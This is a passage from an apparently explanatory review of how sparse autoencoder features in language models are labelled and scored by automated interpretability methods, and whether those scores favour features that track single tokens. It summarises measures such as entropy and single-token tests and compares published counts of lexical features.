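# Do interpretability scores favour features that track single words?

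## How a feature of a language model is labelled and scored

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to describe, in plain words, what the internal parts of a language model respond to. People can describe a few parts by hand, but a large model has too many for this to be practical. Instead, one model, the *explainer*, reads passages of text on which a part is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the *scorer*, tries to predict from the description alone where the part is active in other passages. Accurate predictions give the description a high score. Researchers now use averages of these scores to report how interpretable a model's internal parts are, and to compare methods of dividing a model into parts.

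### From text to features

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which revises every token's list based on the tokens before it. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and those for one token at one layer form a vector $x$. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small open model in which $x$ has 512 entries.

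Reading a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a neuron, a unit that outputs a single number, often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. The only way to summarise what it responds to is to list these things. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic* and usually explain them by *superposition*, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own weighted combination of many neurons. This works only if few of those things are present at once, which is plausible in language, since most text contains no Korean and no HTTP requests. On this view, the units worth describing are these combinations,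 or directions in the space of activations, and researchers have to find them.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that researchers train for that purpose, after the language model itself is finished. It has two halves. In the form that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, give, the encoder is

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E).$$

Here $W_E$ is a matrix and $b_E$ a vector, both learned, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result $h$ is usually much longer than $x$. Each of its entries is one *feature*, and an entry of zero means that the feature is inactive at that token. The decoder then tries to get the original activations back:

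$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D.$$

Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that belongs to one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each in proportion to how strongly it is active. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total activity of the features, and penalising it pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from as few features as possible. $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and the number of features used. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest entries of $h$. For instance, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) kept 32 in most of their experiments in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

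The training loss does not refer to words or concepts. A feature is any direction that helps to reconstruct the model's activations with few features active at once, so someone has to check afterwards whether people can describe it.

The full set of features that an autoencoder learns is its *dictionary*. Bricken and colleagues trained several dictionaries on the same layer of 512 neurons, the largest with 131,072 features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses dictionaries of about that size for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. On average, about 30 to 66 features in each are active at a token, depending on the layer. One dictionary of this size for every layer of a model adds up to millions of features, so labelling had to be automated.

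### Writing the description

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a feature for positions in American football, but they give no score for it.

To find out where each feature was active, Paulo and colleagues first ran their models over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded the features' activity. They then took 32-token excerpts in which a given feature was active, put the active tokens between markers, and listed each one's strength after the excerpt. In an example from their prompt, about a feature for idioms, the tokens of "over the moon" have strengths of 5, 6 and 9. For the football feature, one excerpt would be "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss", with "tight end" between the markers (a tight end is a player who both blocks and catches passes).

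The explainer receives a batch of such excerpts, with instructions to describe briefly what they have in common. For the football feature, its output is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", which becomes the feature's label. The later steps test the feature only through this label.

The explainer's description of a feature depends on which excerpts it sees. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues showed it only the excerpts with the strongest activity, and it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or shields. When they drew excerpts from the whole range of activity, the description also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy on one of the tests below rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, the wider sample worked worse. The description based on the strongest excerpts was about food and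 leftovers and scored 0.89, while the one based on the full range was a vague description of prepositions and articles and scored 0.57. More recent work tends to combine the two approaches. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the range, and has it write a one-sentence description.

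The quality of the explainer has mattered less than one might expect. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the 2023 OpenAI paper that introduced the explain-and-test loop, reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations of neurons than people did. A year later, Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by the open model Llama 3.1 70B scored about as well as those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that both were similar to a human's.

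### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Three tests are in common use, and they differ in what the scorer has to predict.

*Simulation* is the oldest and comes from the same OpenAI work. The scorer reads the description and a text, and predicts for every single token how strongly the feature is active there. On the Gronkowski excerpt it should predict high values for "tight" and "end" and zero elsewhere. Strictly speaking there are no positive and negative examples, because every token has its own target value. The choice of texts does that job instead: the usual set mixes texts on which the feature is most active with texts drawn at random, on most of which a sparse feature does nothing. The score is the Pearson correlation between the real activities $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$, with all tokens of all texts in one pool:

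$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

The bars stand for averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the feature, 0 means that they have no linear relation to it, and a negative score means that they tend to move in the opposite direction. The score doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so a scorer that predicts every value at half its true size still gets a 1.

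Cunningham and colleagues reported the simulation scores of the first five features in one of their dictionaries. A feature described mainly as the number 5 scored 0.57, and one for the letter W and words that begin with it scored 0.55. A feature for parts of people's names scored 0.33, and one for legal terms scored 0.19. The feature described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, below the zero expected from a description with no predictive value.

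Simulation is expensive because the scorer must produce a number for every token. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind much of the open-source code in this area, estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own. Its method costs less because it replaces simulation with yes-or-no questions.

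In *detection*, the scorer sees an excerpt with no tokens marked and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. Positive examples are excerpts in which at least one token activates the feature, and negative examples are excerpts, usually chosen at random, in which none does. Paulo and colleagues illustrate the task with three excerpts. The right answer is yes for the Gronkowski excerpt and no for both a line about names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* and a line about which videos may carry advertisements. EleutherAI's version used fifty positive examples, five from each tenth of the feature's range of activity, so that weak activity counted as much as strong. It also used twenty random negative examples.

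*Fuzzing* tests a description on individual tokens. The scorer sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and answers whether those tokens fit the description. In a positive example, the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active. For a negative example, Paulo and colleagues took an excerpt in which the feature is active but marked randomly chosen inactive tokens. In the football illustration, the right answer is yes when "tight end" is marked, and no when "about" is marked in a sentence on offensive line coaches, even though that sentence concerns football. The right answer is also yes for a third excerpt, which has "running backs" and the "end" of "Defensive end" marked, so evidently the illustrated feature covers positions in general and the word "specifically" in its description is used loosely.

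The name "fuzzing" now refers to more than one method. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the public code many researchers use now creates negatives by marking tokens in excerpts where the feature is not active. A scorer can therefore often reject a negative by its topic alone, which the original design was meant to prevent.

The three tests only partly agree. Across 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation scores, 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, and 0.44 between detection and simulation. Some disagreement between detection and simulation is expected, because a scorer can recognise a relevant passage without knowing which of its tokens activated the feature.

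### Turning answers into a number

The simplest score for detection and fuzzing is accuracy, the share of right answers. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests that Wang and colleagues ran on 90 sparse autoencoders, scores its detection task by the share of excerpts on which the scorer's yes or no matches what the feature actually did. Accuracy misleads when there are unequal numbers of positives and negatives. With EleutherAI's fifty positives and twenty negatives, a scorer that always answers yes is right 71% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of positives that the scorer accepts and the share of negatives that it rejects, so a scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5.

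Many papers report *AUROC* instead, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It requires a measure of the scorer's confidence that each example activates the feature, which can be calculated from the probabilities the scorer assigns to its possible answers. AUROC is the probability that this confidence is higher for a randomly chosen positive example than for a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Suppose the scorer gives the Gronkowski excerpt a 0.6 chance of activating the feature, the months 0.3 and the advertisements 0.1. Both pairs of a positive and a negative example are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1, even though the scorer was not very sure about any of the excerpts.

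Experiments support that baseline. When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer random descriptions, the median fuzzing score was 0.51, against roughly 0.76 for real ones. Heap and colleagues built a control in which each token got new random numbers every time it appeared, so that no word had a stable representation inside the model, and fuzzing AUROC fell close to 0.5. Because guessing scores about 0.5, a fuzzing score of 0.75 is only halfway between guessing and perfection, while a simulation score of 0.75 would be very good.

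### Interpretability rates

An *interpretability rate* sums up a whole dictionary in one number. It is either the average explanation score over a sample of features, or the share of features that a judge rates as interpretable or that pass a threshold.

Early scores relied on human judgement. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had one member of their team rate 412 slices of activity from 162 neurons and features of a one-layer model, without knowing which were neurons and which were features. The rubric gave points for a confident explanation, for how consistently the activity fitted it and for how specific it was, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form a guess, while the median slice of a feature's activity scored 12. This was strong evidence that features are easier to read than neurons, though it rests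 on one rater and a very small model.

Chen recently analysed the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia, a public library of labelled features, stores for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. The scoring language models averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.838, but a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher on the same items.

Comparing these scores requires knowing how each was calculated. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages scores over 1,000 features. Each score is the harmonic mean of the share of active texts that the description matches and the share of inactive texts that it rejects, so it is low if either share is low. A description that fits all four active texts but also wrongly fits three of the four inactive ones scores 0.40 this way and 0.625 by plain accuracy. *ScopeSAE* (2026) has GPT-4o read the contexts that activate a feature most strongly and grade the feature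 on a rubric, with no prediction step. The reported rate is the mean over 100 features, drawn from a pool already filtered by activity and number of contexts. Bricken and colleagues also excluded 460 of their 4,096 features as dead or almost never active before rating any.

When a score is reported as the share of features that pass a test, it depends on the threshold as much as on the test. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the approach to a model of protein structure, a judge picks the one intruder out of five examples, so guessing succeeds 20% of the time. If a feature only has to do significantly better than guessing, 61 of 141 features (43%) count as interpretable. The paper requires an accuracy of at least 50%. Every feature that meets this threshold also passes the weaker test, so at most 43% of features can meet it.

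All these rates count every feature equally, whatever it tracks. A feature that is active on a single word adds as much to the average as one that tracks an argument across paragraphs, and it is surely easier to describe in a sentence and to check. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) whose weights were random, so the networks had learned nothing from text. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those of trained models. It is therefore unclear whether a high interpretability rate shows that researchers have found the concepts a model works with, or mostly that many of its features are easy to describe.

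## Lexical, contextual, compositional and abstract features, and how to tell them apart

Deciding between these two readings requires sorting features by what they respond to. The sorting has to start from each feature's activity, because the explainer's descriptions are a poor guide. Heap and colleagues list a feature from a network whose weights were random apart from its word vectors. In each of the feature's three strongest examples, the only active token is "small". The explainer's description begins "Adjectives describing size, or nouns representing concepts or objects", which makes the feature sound far more general than it is.

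### Four kinds of feature

A *lexical* feature responds to a particular token, or a short sequence of tokens, wherever it appears. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined the first 21 features of a public sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found one that responds to "Pier". Knowing which token the model is reading is enough to predict whether this feature is active.

A *contextual* feature responds to a token only in certain surroundings. In another autoencoder for GPT-2 small, Dooms and Wilhelm found a feature for commas inside parentheses. It is inactive on most commas. The opening parenthesis can be many tokens before the comma, so a short sequence is not enough to determine whether the feature is active.

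A *compositional* feature responds to a combination of conditions, none of which is enough alone. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. They found a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that pushes the model towards answers ending in 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

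An *abstract* feature responds to a meaning, relation or function across different wordings. The same work describes features for the antonym and synonym relations in several languages. To swap one relation for the other inside the model, the researchers had to set the synonym features to about four times their normal activity. This figure was similar in every language, which is fairly good evidence that the languages share these features.

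The four kinds form a scale with unclear borders. Dooms and Wilhelm list a feature for the colon in a time of day, after a number from 1 to 12. It is lexical if "7:" counts as a short sequence, and contextual if it counts as a colon in a certain context. They classify a feature for "weeks", "months" and "years" as a collection of single tokens, though it could equally be called a feature for units of time. They classify a feature for adjectives about fame as partly a collection of tokens and partly an effect of context. For two of the 21 features, they were not sure what the feature responds to.

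A single token can also activate features from different points on the scale. *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a text that ends in "Let w". The autoencoder rebuilds the activations at "w" from a lexical feature for the letter itself, with strength 4, and a contextual feature for a letter that follows "Let", with strength 7.

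Drawing a border anyway means choosing thresholds, and the choice matters a great deal. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for features dominated by one word in the dictionaries of GPT-2 small, which have 294,912 features across twelve layers. They took the twenty strongest activations of each feature and calculated two numbers. *Lexical purity* is the share of the twenty that fall on the same word, regardless of capital letters. The *gap ratio* compares the strongest activation $v_1$ with the second strongest $v_2$:

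$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}.$$

With a purity of at least 0.5 and a gap of at least 0.2, 7,171 features qualified. With 0.7 and 0.4, and a further rule that the token must be a complete word, 148 did. Most of the drop comes from the rule about complete words: at intermediate thresholds, it alone cut the count from 4,227 to 364. Whether fragments such as "Ste" count as words is a matter of definition, and here it changes the answer more than tenfold. (This reference counts them as lexical, because the model reads tokens.)

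A strict definition based on the gap ratio can also miss some of the clearest lexical features. Heap and colleagues show a feature whose three strongest examples are all the word "papers", with strengths of 5.72, 5.69 and 5.66. Its gap ratio is below 0.01 by the formula as written, so it fails every threshold above.

### Consistency and complexity

In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team published two scales for rating features by hand. One measures how well a feature's activity fits a single pattern, and the other measures how sophisticated that pattern is.

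| Score | Activation consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No pattern that the rater can see | A single token, such as "(" |
| 2 | A broad theme without structure | One word in several spellings or languages, such as mentions of dogs |
| 3 | A clear pattern with quite a few exceptions | A phrase, a category or a sentence structure, such as website addresses |
| 4 | A clear pattern with one or two exceptions | High-level structure, such as return statements in code |
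| 5 | A clear pattern with no exceptions | A rich theme across diverse contexts, such as feelings of togetherness |

Newer sparse autoencoder designs rebuild activations more accurately with equally few features, and the team wanted to know whether this makes the features harder to interpret. It compared the standard design with *TopK*, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, and *Gated*, which determines whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active. Raters scored 100 features without knowing which autoencoder each came from. They saw the contexts with the strongest activity and samples from the upper part of the range. The team left out weak activity because it looks different in the newer designs and would have let raters recognise them.

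The raters found no discernible difference between the designs, and the team concluded that any difference must be slight. But they rated only 100 features, a few dozen at most from each design, and the team warned that a couple of unintelligible features can shift the average consistency considerably. The result is reassuring about the newer designs, but it is weak evidence that the designs are equal. The ratings also left out weak activity, where features often stop following their pattern.

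The scales have remained useful for longer than the comparison, because they separate consistency from complexity, which the word "interpretable" conflates. A feature that is active on every "(" and nowhere else scores 5 for consistency and 1 for complexity. A feature for togetherness that includes a couple of odd examples scores 4 for consistency and 5 for complexity. Anyone who looks only at consistency will prefer the bracket feature. Bricken and colleagues' rubric had the same problem, since it gave no points for complexity.

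Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 features from several autoencoders of GPT-2 small for consistency and complexity, without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. The features of a standard autoencoder averaged 3.6 for consistency and 1.1 for complexity, so nearly all of them tracked single tokens. A variant that stores a separate vector for each token, so that its features don't have to encode the token, averaged 3.4 for consistency and 2.9 for complexity. The two are about equal in consistency, with the standard one slightly ahead. Dooms and Wilhelm call these results preliminary because the sample is small, but the 1.8-point difference in complexity is large on a five-point scale.

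Later papers have not always kept both scales. *Towards Universality* (2024) used both, with a language model rating ten strongly activating sentences per feature. *Breaking the Block* (2025) and *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) had a language model rate only activation consistency, and called the result a "monosemanticity score". The name is fair, since a feature for "(" does respond to exactly one thing. But the score doesn't measure complexity, so a high score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found the model's concepts.

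Even when a study scores interpretability and complexity separately, the wording of its questions can link the two scores. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) had annotators rate each from 0 to 1. They judged interpretability partly by whether the feature was "consistently activating on similar tokens", and complexity by whether its tokens were diverse. An annotator who followed the instructions literally would have to give a feature a lower interpretability score for activating on diverse tokens, even though that diversity would raise its complexity score.

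The complexity scale is also hard to apply to contextual features. A feature for commas inside parentheses could score 1 because it tracks a single token, or 3 because it depends on sentence structure. The scale mostly measures how general a feature's theme is, which is separate from how much the feature depends on context.

### Measuring how activity is spread over tokens

Ratings are slow and subjective, so researchers have looked for numbers that they can calculate from a feature's activity. Heap and colleagues used *token distribution entropy*. Let $A_v$ be the feature's total activity on token $v$, added up over all its occurrences in a set of texts. Dividing by the total over all tokens gives the share $p_v$ of the activity that falls on $v$, and the entropy is

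$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{A_v}{\sum_u A_u}.$$

If all the activity falls on one token, $H$ is 0. Suppose that 90% falls on "dog" and 10% on "dogs". Then

$$H = -(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

An even split over eight tokens gives $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Entropy is easier to interpret as $2^H$, the number of equally active tokens that would give the same entropy. This is 8 for the even split and about 1.4 for "dog" and "dogs".

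Papers calculate the entropy differently, so their figures can't be compared directly. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, counted every position at which a feature was active, however weakly, and used the natural logarithm, which gives values about 0.69 times as large as those in bits. Counting positions matters more than the logarithm. For example, a feature might be active with a strength of 10 on fifty occurrences of "dog", and with a strength of 0.5 once each on fifty other tokens. Its entropy is about 0.54 bits if positions are weighted by strength, and about 3.8 bits if they count equally. Heap and colleagues used only the excerpts with the strongest activity, which would probably exclude most of the fifty weak tokens and bring the entropy close to 0. So one paper could classify this feature as lexical and another as diverse, with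 no error in either calculation.

A second measure is the *token concentration ratio*, the share of a feature's activity that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside an entropy rescaled for easier comparison. The ratio is easy to understand, but it can't distinguish a feature for one word from a feature for thirty. Both score 1, although their entropies can be 0 and 4.9 bits. A feature whose activity is spread evenly over 300 tokens scores 0.1.

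Ma and colleagues used these measures to choose where to look for features that track reasoning. Activity was less concentrated on particular tokens in the middle layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B than in the early or late layers, so the middle layers seemed the most promising. They then picked the 100 features at layer 17, about halfway through the model, whose activity differed most between worked solutions to mathematics problems and ordinary text. When they inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text, activity rose for 90 of the 100 features, though the effect was small for 19 of them. A layer with low concentration can evidently still contain many features that a few tokens can activate.

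### Feeding the model a token alone

Entropy and concentration describe which tokens a feature is active on, without accounting for the surrounding text. The *single-token test* removes that text. Dooms and Wilhelm fed GPT-2 small every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, preceded only by the marker that opens every text. They recorded which features were strongly active, defined in their main count as a strength above 5. Any feature active in this test is responding to the token itself, because there is no earlier text. The feature for "Pier" should therefore be active on "Pier" alone, while the feature for commas inside parentheses should be inactive on a lone comma, because there is no bracket.

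They extended the idea with what could be called the *shortest-suffix test*. It takes the text on which a feature is most active and feeds the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on, until the feature becomes active or reaches 90% of its maximum. The number of tokens needed shows how much context the feature depends on. At layer 5 of GPT-2 small, short endings were enough to activate the features, while at layer 10 some needed longer ones. In a related experiment, Dooms and Wilhelm fed the model the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. A minority of the features at layer 8 responded to none of them, and on inspection these features had more interesting meanings.

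Both tests measure dependence on context, which is related to abstractness but distinct from it. One of Dooms and Wilhelm's features is active only when the current token has appeared earlier in the text. A single token can't activate it, and the shortest suffix that does may be very long. It also responds to many different tokens, so its entropy should be high. It therefore looks abstract on every measure so far. It is abstract in the sense that repetition is a relation that doesn't depend on the particular word, but it has nothing to do with what the words mean.

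It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude that a feature is limited to a list of words because a single token activates it. Activation on a single token shows only that the feature doesn't need context. For example, Dooms and Wilhelm also found a feature for health hazards. Such a feature might well be active on "asbestos" alone, because the word is enough to suggest the hazard.

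Technical details of the autoencoder can also distort the results of tests of this kind. When Cho and colleagues looked at activity, they found almost no single-token features in LlamaScope, a public set of autoencoders for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1. They attribute this to a conversion after training, which changed how strongly features are active. So they compared each feature's direction in the decoder with the model's vectors for input tokens, which doesn't require measuring activity. This method found 2,872 single-token features, and each was active on its expected token at least once in a test on real text.

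### Hard cases

The table applies the measures to six features. Some are invented, and for simplicity each feature's activity is split evenly over its tokens.

| Feature | Entropy (bits) | Concentration ratio | Token fed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pier" | 0 | 1 | active |
| "of", only in phrases about colour | 0 | 1 | inactive |
| "dog" in eight languages | 3 | 1 | active |
| 300 tokens that contain the same letters | 8.2 | 0.1 | active |
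| 300 words for health hazards | 8.2 | 0.1 | mostly active |
| 300 unrelated tokens (noise) | 8.2 | 0.1 | no regular pattern |

The feature for "of" is active in "a deep shade of" and inactive in "a cup of". It is contextual because it depends on what the phrase is about, but its entropy and concentration are identical to those of the feature for "Pier". Compositional features can also have low entropy. If the feature for sums of 6 and 9 is active only at the equals sign, its entropy is 0, even though it depends on the numbers being added. Low entropy therefore shows only that a feature is active on few tokens, not that it is lexical. The single-token test is needed to check whether those tokens are enough on their own to activate it.

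The error goes the other way for the feature that responds to "dog" in eight languages. Its entropy of 3 bits suggests some variety, but a list of eight tokens predicts it perfectly, without any context. Anthropic's scale puts it at 2 out of 5, just above a single token. One could reasonably object that it responds to one meaning across eight wordings, which is almost the definition of an abstract feature. Whether it tracks the meaning or only the eight tokens depends on whether it is also active on the word in a ninth language, or on a description of a dog that never uses the word. The numbers in the table can't show this, because they only summarise the tokens on which the feature has been active so far.

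High entropy is the least informative result. The last three features in the table have the same entropy and the same concentration, yet one is about spelling, one is about a concept and one is about nothing. The same thing happens in real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, differing only in their random starting values, to see which features reappear. The features that almost always reappeared ranged from single words, with low entropy, to concepts with many wordings, with high entropy. Those that almost never reappeared also fell into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group, but they ranged from punctuation to fragments of words. So a high-entropy feature may well be about letters. Noise can also have high entropy, as it consistently did in Heap and colleagues' control, in which tokens had no stable representation.

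One way to separate noise from concepts is to check whether the tokens a feature is active on belong to the same category. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) did this for a model trained on medical records, where every token belongs to a clinical category. At layer 6, features were active on an average of 29.9 different tokens, but for 92.2% of features, more than half of the activity fell within one category. Noisy features would probably be much less concentrated, unless a single category dominates the records. The method is harder to apply to ordinary language because words have no agreed set of categories, and features for spelling would need categories of their own.

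Another option is to combine entropy with the explanation score, which was low in the control. In the trained model, Heap and colleagues found some features with high entropy and high scores, which means they are active on many tokens that one description covers. This is the best evidence for abstraction that these measures can give. It rules out noise but not spelling, because "words that contain *ing*" is also an accurate description of a feature with many tokens. Keeping only features that fail the single-token test would remove the spelling features, but probably most features for health hazards too. To tell a feature for a concept from one for a long list of words, researchers have to change the words, keep the meaning, and see whether the feature stays active.

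## How many features track single words, and why

Researchers found lexical features as soon as they began to train sparse autoencoders on language models. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues described features for apostrophes, full stops, "the" and newline characters, each active on nothing else. Some of these also depended on context. One apostrophe feature responded to contractions such as "I'll" and "they'll", and another to "don't" and "won't". These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such features exist but not how common they are.

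### Two counts of one dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm give the highest estimate. In a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, they estimate that 35 to 45% of features mainly rebuild common single tokens and almost 70% rebuild common pairs of tokens. The two groups must overlap, since they add up to more than 100%.

In the single-token test, which is part of the evidence, 76% of the features at layer 8 responded to at least one token fed to the model alone. Responding to a lone token doesn't make a feature lexical, as the example of health hazards showed, so Dooms and Wilhelm checked whether the response predicts what activates the feature in longer text. The token that drew the strongest response was the right prediction for 39% of these features, and at least one of the tokens that drew a response was right for 66%. Those are about 30% and 50% of all features at the layer. The paper's range of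 35 to 45% lies between these two figures, though the paper doesn't derive it from them.

The hand classification of the first 21 features at the same layer is also consistent with this. Nine (43%) respond to a single token, such as "told" or "With". Four more respond to a short list of tokens and three to a list of pairs, for a total of 16 (76%). The sample is small, but the features were not chosen for being simple.

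Cho and colleagues examined the same dictionary and got a very different answer. With their standard thresholds, they found 364 single-token features across all twelve layers, one of them at layer 8. They report the total as 1.48%, but they divided by the 24,576 features of one layer. As a share of all 294,912 features, it is 0.12%.

The two counts differ so much because Cho and colleagues count something much narrower. Their rules reject fragments of words and even features that respond about equally to every occurrence of one word. Their loosest thresholds, which allow fragments, still give only 12,847 features, or 4.4%. Their count is best read as covering an extreme kind of lexical feature, and it is little help in estimating how many features a list of tokens would predict.

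Dooms and Wilhelm's estimate is more relevant to that broader question, but it covers one dictionary of a small model from 2019. In their ratings, features from the public dictionary averaged 2.5 on Anthropic's complexity scale, well above the 1.1 for the standard autoencoder they trained on the same layer. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the share of lexical features depends partly on the autoencoder, so another dictionary could give a different figure.

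### Lexical features by depth and by autoencoder

Of Cho and colleagues' 364 features, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. GPT-2 has not yet combined a token with the ones before it there, so a feature in that layer almost has to be lexical. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covers 3.5 million features in five models, also reports a concentration in layer 0. It finds that the share of single-token features falls as models grow and is about 46 times higher in GemmaScope, Google's public autoencoders for its Gemma models, than in LlamaScope.

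None of these three findings is as general as it sounds. Cho and colleagues found single-token features spread over many layers of Gemma 2 2B, with only 3% of them at layer 0, but the even spread is largely a result of how they counted. They used their other method, which compares feature directions with token vectors and accepts only features above the 99th percentile of their layer, so it can never find more than about 1% of the features in any layer. The decline with model size is also hard to interpret. They give 0.47% for Gemma 2 2B, which is 77 features if the percentage is of one layer's width, as before, yet they list 82 for layer 0 alone.

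Most of the 46-fold gap seems to come from the counting method, which relies on feature activity that the conversion of LlamaScope distorted. The method based on directions classes 0.27% of features as single-token in Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.26% and 0.96%, depending on the layer, in Gemma 2 9B. By that method the gap is at most about 3.5-fold, though the 1% ceiling could be hiding a larger one. Cho and colleagues themselves treat the 46-fold figure as an upper bound.

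Measures that grade every feature avoid the problem of thresholds. As the previous section noted, activity in Gemma 3 4B is least concentrated on particular tokens in the middle layers. Ma and colleagues also give figures for the features that best separated worked solutions from ordinary text. On mathematics problems, 32 of the top 100 features at layer 17 had more than half of their activity on 30 tokens, compared with 47 at layer 22 and 48 at layer 27. On a set of general questions, the counts at the same layers were 63, 69 and 71. The two sets of problems selected different features, but the gap suggests that concentration depends on the text as well as the layer.

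Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, approached depth from another side. They took moments at which a feature was active and calculated how much a small change to each earlier token's vector would alter the feature's activity. Squaring these influences and dividing by their sum gives a share $p_t$ for each position, and the entropy of the shares is the feature's *nonlocality*:

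$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

$H$ is 0 if only the current token matters and 6 bits if all 64 tokens of a passage matter equally. In Gemma 2 2B, average nonlocality rose with depth and levelled off around layers 13 to 16 of 26. Models from three families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

By both measures, features become less lexical between the early and middle layers. The measures give different results for the late layers, where concentration rises again but nonlocality doesn't fall. One plausible explanation is that late layers help predict the next word. A feature that helps predict "York" may be active almost only on "New", which makes it concentrated, while still depending on earlier text about where someone lives. If so, many late features that look lexical from the tokens they are active on are contextual.

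### Do larger dictionaries hold more of them?

The evidence on dictionary size appears to conflict. Dooms and Wilhelm fed single tokens to GPT-2 small and found that features in larger dictionaries each respond to fewer tokens. Small dictionaries have no room for individual tokens, medium ones have features for groups of tokens, and large ones have features for specific tokens. Cho and colleagues also found that the share of single-token features increased with dictionary size, from 0.8% in dictionaries with four times as many entries as the activations have dimensions to 1.48% in those with 32 times as many.

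But in the discussion under a longer post on the same work, Dooms and Wilhelm gave figures that suggest the opposite. They compared each feature's direction with vectors that stand for single tokens. In a dictionary 64 times as wide as the activations, about 25% of features were similar to one of these vectors. In smaller dictionaries, the share was as high as 66%.

These results are compatible because they come from tests of different things. A feature shared by "recipe", "recipes" and a few related words has a direction fairly close to each of their vectors, so it counts as token-like in a test of similarity, but it may well fail a test for one dominant word. As the dictionary grows, the shared feature can split into separate ones that pass both tests. So the features become more specific even if the fraction that resembles some token falls.

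The share of token-like features can also fall while their number rises. A dictionary 64 times as wide as GPT-2 small's activations has 49,152 features, so 25% is about 12,300 token-like features. If the 66% belongs to a dictionary a quarter of that size, that dictionary would have only about 8,100. GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens, so a dictionary that keeps growing must eventually include features that represent something else. Large dictionaries also contain more dead features, which never or almost never activate, and these lower the share of every other kind.

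So larger dictionaries probably hold more lexical features, and more specific ones, but the evidence is mixed on whether they hold a larger proportion. The proportion matters because an interpretability rate is an average over features.

### Frequent tokens and their neighbours

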